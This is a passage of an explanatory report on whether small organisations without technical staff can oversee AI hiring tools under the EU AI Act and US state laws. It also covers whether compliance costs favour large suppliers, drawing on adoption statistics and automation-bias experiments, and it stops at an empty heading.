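# Can organisations without technical staff oversee AI, and do compliance costs favour large suppliers?

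## Deployers, suppliers and the meaning of oversight and concentration

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it from another firm. Laws on AI, especially the European Union's AI Act, still make the organisation using a system partly responsible for it, including for having people oversee it. Lawyers, psychologists and economists have each studied some aspect of whether small organisations can provide this oversight and whether compliance costs favour large suppliers over small ones.

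A recruitment agency with 40 staff, none of them engineers, might buy a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. When 600 people apply for a client's warehouse jobs, a recruiter reads only the 60 CVs the tool ranks highest and decides whom to interview. If the tool has marked down everyone with a two-year gap in employment, the recruiter sees nothing wrong, because the people it harmed are among the 540 whose CVs nobody opened.

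Can the agency oversee this tool, meaning that someone there would notice such an error and could act on it? Does the duty to oversee it also change which supplier the agency chooses? An owner who cannot judge the tool may look for a supplier who can vouch for it. A large supplier with a compliance department and a certificate may seem safer than a start-up whose tool ranks applicants better. If enough buyers reason this way, a rule written to protect applicants also moves business towards large suppliers.

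### The parties and their tasks

The AI Act, as amended by the EU in July 2026, defines a deployer as any person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. "Supplier" is the everyday word for a provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

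The agency is a deployer. It would become a provider if it paid a contractor to build a screening tool and used that tool under the agency's own name, because the Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use the output, so a London agency that sends ranked lists to an employer in Dublin falls under it.

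A non-expert deployer is a deployer with no staff able to test or audit an AI system technically. This depends only loosely on size. A hospital with 3,000 employees may have nobody who can audit a diagnostic model, while everyone at a five-person software firm may be able to.

Human oversight means that people monitor a system and have the ability and authority to notice errors, override outputs and stop it. Authority is easier to provide than ability, since the agency's owner can tell the recruiter that she may ignore the ranking whenever she likes. But ability does not always require an engineer. The recruiter could read 30 CVs chosen at random from the bottom 540, which would quickly reveal whether the tool was rejecting half the good applicants. This check would be much less effective at finding a rarer fault. If the tool had wrongly rejected one in 50 of those people, or about 11, a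 sample of 30 would include none of them more than half the time.

Assurance is evidence that a system meets a standard, such as tests, audits, certificates and impact assessments. Someone with technical skill has to produce it, often before the sale, whereas oversight continues for as long as the system runs. A non-expert deployer can read this evidence but not produce it, and much of it comes from the seller. Under the Act's definitions, the provider specifies the system's intended purpose. The provider also writes the deployer's instructions for proper use. Systems count as high-risk if they are used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or as safety components of regulated products. These systems also undergo a conformity assessment, which is a process for demonstrating that they meet the Act's requirements.

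### Three layers of the market

The agency's supplier probably built its product on an AI model that another company trained. Model developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large general-purpose models, application firms build products on those models, and deployers use the products. For example, a start-up selling a CV-screening tool can send each CV to a developer's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and pay by the amount of text processed.

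This arrangement makes it cheaper to become an application firm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy, gives the example of a start-up that adds a chatbot from a third-party model to its financial analysis software. Using another company's model may cut fixed costs and let smaller firms compete, provided, the OECD says, that access to the models is broad, affordable and non-discriminatory. The application firm avoids the large cost of training its own model but becomes dependent on the model's supplier.

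Concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, can therefore rise in one layer and fall in another. If two hundred start-ups enter the market for recruitment software and all rent the same model, the application layer becomes less concentrated and the model layer more concentrated. A costly rule for application firms could instead concentrate the application layer by driving out start-ups, while model developers compete as before. Concentration can also rise among deployers. If small recruitment agencies give up their tools because they cannot afford to oversee them, large agencies may take their clients.

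The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds different patterns among firms that adopt AI and firms that develop it. Adoption of non-generative AI, the older kind that classifies and predicts, was not associated with significant increases in adopters' market power. Among developers, concentration in AI innovation was associated with concentration in sales, and firms with more AI patents saw faster growth in markups, the margin of price over cost, especially in the information and communication sector. The study also describes an active start-up sector in which large incumbents frequently buy start-ups. These findings are correlations, and they concern AI in general rather than the cost of regulating it. Still, they suggest that a claim about "concentration in AI" is hard to assess without knowing which layer it refers to, such as developers or adopters.

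### AI use and AI skills by size of organisation

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. The share was 7.7% in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, so nearly all the growth since 2021 came after 2023.

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, classes firms with 10 to 49 people as small, those with 50 to 249 as medium and those with 250 or more as large, so the 40-person agency is a small firm. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) quotes Eurostat figures showing that 41% of large firms, 21% of medium firms and 11% of small firms used AI in 2024. AI World, also using Eurostat data, reports increases over the following year of 13.9 for large firms and 5.8 for small ones. If these are percentage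 points, about 55% of large firms and 17% of small ones used AI in 2025, a gap of 38 points, compared with 24 in 2023.

In 2026, 62.9% of large firms, 28.8% of medium firms and 15.3% of small firms in Latvia used AI, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Use was much higher in Finland, at 55% of enterprises, up 17 percentage points in a year. Among Finnish firms with at least 100 employees, the share was 83%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The size gap appears to be general. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026), written for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, Ilaria Colajanni found small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) behind in every country she examined.

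Surveys that define AI use more broadly find many more small firms using it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) found that 46% of firms with 1 to 499 employees used AI in autumn 2025. The survey counted a firm if any employee used AI for work, and it counted AI features in software the firm already had. Its respondents were a convenience sample, which the Reserve Banks weighted to resemble the population of small firms. A Eurobarometer survey of European SMEs and mid-caps, which The Brussels Times reported in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), put the figure at 42%, but it included "algorithmic management", software for organising work that only sometimes involves AI.

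Much of this use is shallow. Of the American firms using AI, 49% were experimenting, 44% had partly integrated it and 7% had fully integrated it. Writing and marketing were the most common tasks, at 83%, and a bad marketing email does less harm than a bad rejection. The European survey is closer to the agency's case. In it, 36% of users monitored performance and productivity with these tools, and 30% used them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. Companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated, so a person has some part in nearly all decisions, though it is unclear how much that person contributes.

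Small firms also tend to use off-the-shelf AI products, as most respondents did in the OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 SMEs in 12 countries that does not claim to be representative. Buying ready-made AI was already common before the recent boom. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 53% of the EU firms using AI in 2021 had bought ready-to-use commercial software or systems.

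Skills are harder to measure than adoption. AI World reports that 70.3% of EU firms that considered AI but did not go ahead named a lack of relevant skills, the most common obstacle. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* points out that only 11.1% of EU firms were in that position in 2025, so the firms naming skills made up 7.76% of all those surveyed. The survey excludes businesses with fewer than ten people. Euronews (2026) puts the share at 10.32% among companies with more than 250 employees, probably because more of them had considered AI. The higher figure does not show that large companies have a greater shortage of skills.

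The Eurostat question also misses the agency, since the agency did go ahead. The evidence on firms like it is indirect. In the Eurobarometer survey, 48% of companies cited a lack of expertise as a barrier, compared with 49% for legal uncertainty and 50% for investment costs. In the American survey, accuracy was the most common difficulty among firms already using AI, at 46%, against 25% among firms that only planned to use it, perhaps because people notice errors only once they start using AI. As another rough proxy, Statistics Finland found that 43% of Finnish firms had their own staff carry out data analytics. The other 57% would presumably struggle to test an AI system, and Finland is one of the more digital economies in Europe. Together, these figures make it likely that many other deployers lack expertise too, though none of them is a direct count.

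### Fixed and variable costs

A fixed compliance cost stays about the same however many customers or users a firm serves, while a variable one grows with each customer, user or decision. If a firm has q customers, a fixed cost of F and a variable cost of v per customer, its compliance cost per customer is F/q + v.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier of CV-screening tools must spend €200,000 on testing and documentation before it may sell, and then €50 a year answering each customer's compliance questions. In the first year, it spends €10,050 per customer if it has 20 customers, but €150 if it has 2,000. The €50 is the same for both, so the larger supplier's advantage comes entirely from spreading the €200,000 over more customers.

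Deployers face the same split between fixed and variable costs. Writing an oversight procedure and training a recruiter to follow it costs the agency roughly the same whether 500 people apply in a year or 50,000. Reading the CVs that the tool rejected is a variable cost, of the kind that firms buy AI to avoid. In customer support, an AI agent costs $0.25 to $0.50 per interaction and a human agent $3 to $6, according to an industry estimate cited by the OECD. A firm that had a person review every interaction in full would lose most of that saving, so firms have a constant incentive to check less.

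### Measuring concentration and the effect of a rule

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of all N firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. A market of four suppliers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% scores 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

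If the smallest supplier leaves because it cannot pay for compliance, and its customers spread across the others in proportion to size, the remaining shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2%, and the index rises by 19% to about 3,580. The index reaches 3,800 if the customers all choose the market leader, but only 3,400 if they all choose the smallest remaining supplier. A rule therefore concentrates a market more if it also makes buyers cautious and sends them to the best-known supplier than if it only drives out a small one.

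The index can rise because one firm built a better product, and it doesn't measure prices or quality. It also depends on how the analyst defines the market. If the four suppliers above all rent the same model, the HHI is 3,000 for screening tools but 10,000 for the models they run on.

A rise in the HHI after a new law does not prove that the law caused it, since the market might have concentrated anyway. Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, addresses this mainly through difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group the law affected with the change in a group it did not. If the HHI for suppliers to European websites rose from 3,000 to 3,400 after the law, and the HHI for suppliers to comparable American websites rose from 3,000 to 3,150, the estimated effect of the law is 400 minus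 150, or 250 points. The two groups need not start at the same level, but the method assumes that they would have moved in parallel without the law, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, which helps but cannot rule out another event that affected only one of them in 2018. The GDPR also binds firms outside Europe that offer services to people in the EU. If American websites changed their suppliers in the same direction for that reason, subtracting the American change removes part of the law's effect and makes the estimate too small.

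## What the law requires of a deployer

From 2 December 2027, the recruitment agency will be legally required to assign competent people to oversee its CV-screening tool. This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff, but it did not change the duty to assign competent overseers.

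### Start dates and the literacy duty

The December 2027 date applies to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, falls under Annex I. Duties for those systems start on 2 August 2028, so a clinic with an AI diagnostic device has eight months longer than the agency. Delays in writing technical standards helped cause the postponement, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

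Orrick adds that a system on the market before its start date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The agency could buy a tool in 2027 and have none of these duties until the supplier substantially modifies it. It is hard to predict how long that would take. Suppliers update AI products often, but the Act defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. It isn't obvious how to apply this definition to an old tool that never had a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

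The literacy duty in Article 4 covers every AI system, whether high-risk or not, and has applied since February 2025. Deployers originally had to ensure, as best they could, that staff using AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lewis Silkin advises that in practice this means documenting training and awareness programmes without certifying anyone's competence. An afternoon course and an attendance list might be enough for the agency.

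Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, which the amendment to the Act did not change, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The Act prescribes no exam or qualification, so each deployer has to work out for itself what competence is needed to oversee its system.

### The provider's design and the deployer's overseer

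Article 14 is the best guide to that competence, although it is addressed to providers. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, either by building oversight measures into the system, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a CV-screening tool, a built-in measure could be a warning when the tool rejects an unusually large share of one group. A measure for the deployer could be a weekly check of randomly chosen rejections. The deployer supplies the person who responds to the warning or reads the CVs.

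The provider must enable that person to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should raise doubt
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

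Interpreting the output can take some technical knowledge. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and suppliers often express it in technical measures. If the instructions give a precision of 87%, then 87% of the applicants that the tool put forward in testing were suitable. That figure doesn't measure how many suitable applicants the tool rejected, which is the error that matters in the agency's case. For that, the recruiter needs recall, the share of suitable applicants that the tool put forward. She could learn the difference in ten minutes, but someone would first have to realise that she needed to learn it.

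The provider may lack information too. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined tools that use another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. They worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions that a provider should be able to answer. They concluded that a provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, and that this lack of transparency makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the tool. They based this on legal and technical analysis and have not yet tested it with deployers.

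The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For a CV tool, one overseer can be enough.

### The deployer's duties one by one

Most of the deployer's duties are in Article 26, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended. Deployers may organise their own resources as they like, so the Act does not reserve any duty for a lawyer or an engineer. The table's last column is a judgement based on what each duty involves.

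| Duty | What it would mean for the agency | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions (Art. 26(1)) | Turn the instructions into a routine and check that recruiters follow it | A manager |
| Assign competent overseers (Art. 26(2)) | Name a recruiter, train her, and give her time and power to overrule the ranking | A manager, with training from someone who understands the tool |
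| Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, where the deployer controls them (Art. 26(4)) | Enter accurate job descriptions and check that the tool suits the applicants | A manager for relevance, a technician for representativeness |
| Monitor the system (Art. 26(5)) | Look for odd rankings and tell the provider about problems | A trained recruiter for single errors, often a technician for patterns |
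| Suspend use and report a risk (Art. 26(5)) | Stop using the tool and tell the provider or distributor and the authority | A manager, with a lawyer to judge when the duty applies |
| Report serious incidents (Art. 26(5)) | Tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority | A manager and a lawyer |
| Keep logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them (Art. 26(6)) | Set the retention period and check that someone can retrieve the logs | A manager, with a technician to interpret them |
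| Inform workers and their representatives (Art. 26(7)) | Tell them before using the tool in the workplace | A manager |
| Inform affected people (Art. 26(11)) | Tell applicants that the agency uses the tool | A manager, with wording from a lawyer |
| Explain decisions on request (Art. 86) | Describe the tool's role in a rejection and the main elements of the decision | A manager or lawyer, with information from the supplier |
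| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Art. 27) | Usually nothing, as the duty falls on other kinds of deployer | A manager and a lawyer, with technical help on some risks |

A manager and a lawyer could carry out most of this list. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the consultant Sharma describes assessing about a dozen organisations and repeatedly finding the same gaps. The organisations had no full list of the AI systems they used and no written reasons for classifying a system as high-risk or not. When asked who oversaw a system, they pointed to an organisation chart, but they needed a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened. They also had no incident plan and no proof that they kept the right logs. Sharma runs a firm in this field and gives impressions rather than counts. Even so, none of these gaps takes an engineer to fill, though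 an agency could fill them all and still overlook a fault in its ranking.

Monitoring is the duty most likely to need technical skill. Suppose 100 of the agency's 600 applicants have a two-year gap in employment. If gaps made no difference to the ranking, about ten of them would be among the top 60. Finding none would be strong evidence of a problem. A manager could do this count in a spreadsheet, but she would first have to think of checking employment gaps, out of all the features that might matter, whereas an experienced tester would have a list of such checks.

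Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider's instructions largely determine what the agency looks for. The agency must suspend the tool only if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If nobody opens the rejected CVs, the agency may never have such a reason. A regulator could reply that the agency failed to monitor properly, but this would be hard to argue if the agency had followed the instructions and they did not mention rejected applicants.

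Deciding what counts as a serious incident is mainly a lawyer's job. The definition includes deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A tool that unlawfully discriminated against women would probably qualify. Rejecting people with employment gaps might amount to such discrimination, since women more often take time out to care for children. To decide, the lawyer would need figures from monitoring the tool's rejections.

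The duty to inform people is easier to meet. Deployers must tell people about Annex III systems even if the systems only assist in decisions about them, so the duty applies to the agency even when a recruiter makes the final choice. The Austrian regulator RTR gives filtering job applications as an example. Its guide also lists recruitment tools among the systems employers must tell their staff and staff representatives about.

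### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment describes whom the system might harm and what the deployer will do about it. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must write one if they use an Annex III system for anything except critical infrastructure. Article 27 also requires one from any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

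An ordinary private recruitment agency is therefore outside Article 27. A town council that used the same tool to hire its own staff would have to do an assessment. The council would also have to check that the tool was listed in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and could not use the tool if it wasn't.

The council must describe the process in which it will use the tool, for how long and how often, and which groups the tool is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, how people will oversee the tool, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

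A personnel manager could write most of this, because it concerns the council's own procedures. Identifying specific risks is harder, and the council must take the provider's information into account. The Act also lets deployers rely on a provider's existing assessment in similar cases. The 2026 amendment lets them refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR may already require. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, must supply a questionnaire template. These measures save time but don't help a council recognise a risk that neither it nor the provider has thought of.

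### Which reliefs reach deployers

The amendment extended several SME concessions to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Orrick lists these concessions as simpler technical documentation, more proportionate quality management, priority access to regulatory sandboxes and lower caps on fines.

Most of these concessions help providers. Only providers have to write the technical documentation and run the quality management system. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision, are for providers and prospective providers. The agency would gain from these measures only indirectly, for example if its supplier charged less or a small supplier stayed in business. The caps on fines can help a small deployer directly, because deployers can also be fined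 for breaching Article 26.

Small deployers also get some practical support. The Commission and national governments must help providers and deployers, "in particular SMEs", with AI literacy, and the Commission must publish examples of how to comply. Deployers of every size can use the impact assessment template.

Article 26 gives an agency with 40 staff the same duties as one with 4,000. Each can choose how to carry them out, and the oversight measures should suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The one exception is for financial institutions, which can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already bind them. A bank therefore doesn't have to set up a second monitoring system, whereas a small recruitment agency has no existing one to reuse.

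### Rules in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 26. Federal discrimination law applies to hiring whether or not an employer uses AI, but duties specific to deployers come from states and cities. Colorado's are the closest to the EU's.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 (Colorado legislature, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new law drops the earlier one's extensive risk-management and impact-assessment requirements and relies on notices, explanations and human review instead.

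The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including by ranking them. If the agency recruited for warehouses in Denver, it would have to tell applicants in advance that it used such a tool, which it could do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. That would mean at least 540 explanations for the warehouse jobs, though software could write most of the text. The agency would also have to keep records for three years.

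Rejected applicants could then ask how to correct wrong personal data, and could request "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. She must consider the primary evidence, understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and not default to that output. If one in twenty of the 540 asked for a review, the recruiter would have 27 CVs to read.

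Colorado's law describes a reviewer's work more concretely than the EU's does, but the review starts with a complaint. Deployers have no separate duty to monitor a tool or suspend it. A manager and a lawyer could handle nearly everything the law requires, which makes it easier for a non-expert deployer to follow. A recruiter who did all 27 reviews might notice the problem with employment gaps, but if few people complained, the fault would probably go unnoticed.

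The law does not exempt small organisations, and it also covers non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation if it can still be corrected. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the first fiscal year, assuming the law would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. A small deployer is unlikely to face an inspection unless someone complains.

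The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027 and published an interim draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the draft presumes a tool influenced a decision whenever the reviewer saw its output and reached a consistent result. This presumption would cover a recruiter who independently agreed with the ranking, although the agency could rebut it with evidence of her own review. The draft also requires deployers to name the sources of personal data and presumes that they know their suppliers' sources. The Chamber has an interest in weaker rules, but its objection to this requirement is especially relevant to the agency, which would depend on its supplier to identify the sources. The privacy group EPIC and two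 consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

California's rules also start on 1 January 2027, but many small deployers fall outside them. They cover businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a tool counts only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid this by having someone who understands the output and has the authority to change the decision analyse the output along with other relevant information. The agency's recruiter does this for at most the top 60 applicants, so the tool would probably still count for the other 540. Businesses must generally offer an opt-out or a human appeal, except for some hiring tools that assess only ability to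 do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer or employment agency may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace a person's discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

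The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool put forward 12% of men and 8% of women, the impact ratio for women would be 8 divided by 12, or 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The auditor does the calculation, so the agency would not need a technician. But the audit would reveal the problem with employment gaps only if gaps were more common in one of the groups it compared.

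Congress could override some of these rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording might not affect deployers' duties, since an agency that uses a hiring tool does not develop a model. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan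 still expected the Colorado and California rules to take effect on 1 January.

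## Whether a person without technical training can catch an AI system's errors

A recruiter with no technical training can catch some of a CV-screening tool's errors, mainly those that are visible in a single CV and that her knowledge of the job helps her recognise. She is unlikely to notice a bias that appears only across hundreds of decisions. Her review can add more mistakes than it removes, because she will sometimes overrule the tool when it was right.

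### The steps of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act and intervenes. The table applies this loop to the recruitment agency and adds a search for patterns, which needs different data.

| Step | At the agency | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a possible error | See an experienced forklift driver in 400th place | Access to the CV and knowledge of warehouse work |
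| Judge it | Decide whether the ranking is wrong or only surprising | Knowledge of the job and the client |
| Override it | Move the driver onto the shortlist | Authority, time and software that allows it |
| Find patterns | Compare the tool's results for men and women over a year | Pooled data on many applicants, and some statistics |
| Fix the cause | Have someone retrain or reconfigure the tool | Technical knowledge, usually the supplier's |

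An engineer who had never hired warehouse staff might do worse than the recruiter at the first two steps. But the recruiter probably couldn't tell whether the tool misread one CV because it was badly scanned or misreads every CV in that format. The engineer could find out by submitting the same CV in two formats.

Someone who sees only their own cases will find it hard to spot a pattern in an AI system's errors. Suppose a recruitment agency's AI tool puts forward 12% of men and 8% of women who are equally suitable. A recruiter who handles 50 of each would see about six men and four women on her shortlists, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the agency handles 5,000 of each in a year, the tool would put forward about 600 men and 400 women, a gap far too large for chance. To find that gap, someone has to pool the results, and the agency has to know its applicants' sex. Gaube and colleagues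 call this kind of monitoring systemic oversight, as opposed to correcting single outputs in real time, and give fairness between groups as an example.

Appointing more overseers does not necessarily help. When the same researchers applied their framework to a hiring case with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would feel responsible.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

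Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so she corrects 30 and misses 20. She also wrongly overrides 5% of the 950 correct outputs, which creates about 48 new errors. After her review, about 68 outputs are wrong, compared with 50 without it.

Let c be her catch rate and f her false-override rate, with W wrong outputs and R correct ones. Review removes c × W errors and adds f × R, so it reduces the total only if c × W is larger than f × R. Rearranged, the condition is:

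c / f > R / W

In the example, R/W is 950/50, or 19, and the reviewer's ratio is 60/5, or 12. To break even, she would have to cut her false override rate to about 3.2%, or catch 95% of the errors without overriding more correct outputs.

The same reviewer would be useful with a worse tool. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the threshold would be 4, and she would cut the errors from 200 to 120. If only ten were wrong, the threshold would be 99, which hardly anyone could meet. People may also check good tools less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people over-relied on consistently accurate automation more than on automation whose accuracy varied. If so, a more accurate tool would raise the threshold and also lower the reviewer's catch rate.

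The condition assumes that every mistake does equal harm and that overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. Harm is often unequal. If wrongly rejecting a good applicant does twice as much harm as interviewing a weak one, and the tool's errors are all wrongful rejections, the threshold falls from 19 to 9.5, so the reviewer's 12 is enough.

The result also depends on which outputs she reviews. Suppose a warning system picks out 200 of the 1,000 outputs, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewing only those 200, she would correct 24 errors and add eight, leaving 34. Her skill is the same, but errors are more common among the outputs she reviews.

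### What reviewers catch in experiments

Psychologists were studying automation bias long before current AI systems existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. The recruiter who never opens the bottom 540 CVs risks errors of omission.

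Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how often people catch different types of error. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that they could find only by understanding the rules for what to count, although those rules were on the screen.

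The figure in one table was correct, but participants needed to know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased energy to recognise this. Only 21% got it right, so most rejected a correct answer. Lack of knowledge can therefore make reviewers both miss more errors and override more correct outputs. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches 31% of its errors does more good than harm only if she overrides fewer than 1.6% of its correct outputs.

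Overall, participants judged about two thirds of the scored figures correctly. The supposed AI got only three of the seven right, but few organisations would buy a tool that inaccurate. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one made fewer corrections, probably to save effort. Participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, but the researchers measured this attitude and did not assign it, so other traits may explain the difference.

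*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the agency's work. The 528 participants completed 1,526 trials, and in each trial they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two White and two non-White candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured neither group, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When simulated AI recommendations for high-status jobs favoured only one group, participants preferred that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. When the bias was milder, their choices closely followed the recommendations.

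Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a significant difference. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted towards them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand moved choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but the individual comparisons behind this figure were not statistically significant.

The four candidates were equally good, so a participant could have defended any shortlist drawn from them. Reading the CVs more closely would not have revealed the bias, but comparing the recommendations across many trials would have revealed it quickly. This may be why hiring experience did not help.

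Professionals did not prevent discrimination in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

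The researchers showed participants how each characteristic affected the AI's grade, and warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, they followed the generic AI as readily as other participants followed the fair one. Participants without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI tended to favour men. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

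These professionals followed the AI much less closely than Wilson's participants did. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe them as averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias. The tasks may explain the difference. Wilson's candidates were equally qualified, so a recommendation could decide between them, while Gaudeul's applicants differed in ways that participants had their own opinions about. In interviews afterwards, professionals asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Most recruiters get little such feedback, because they never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

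### Expertise, training and design

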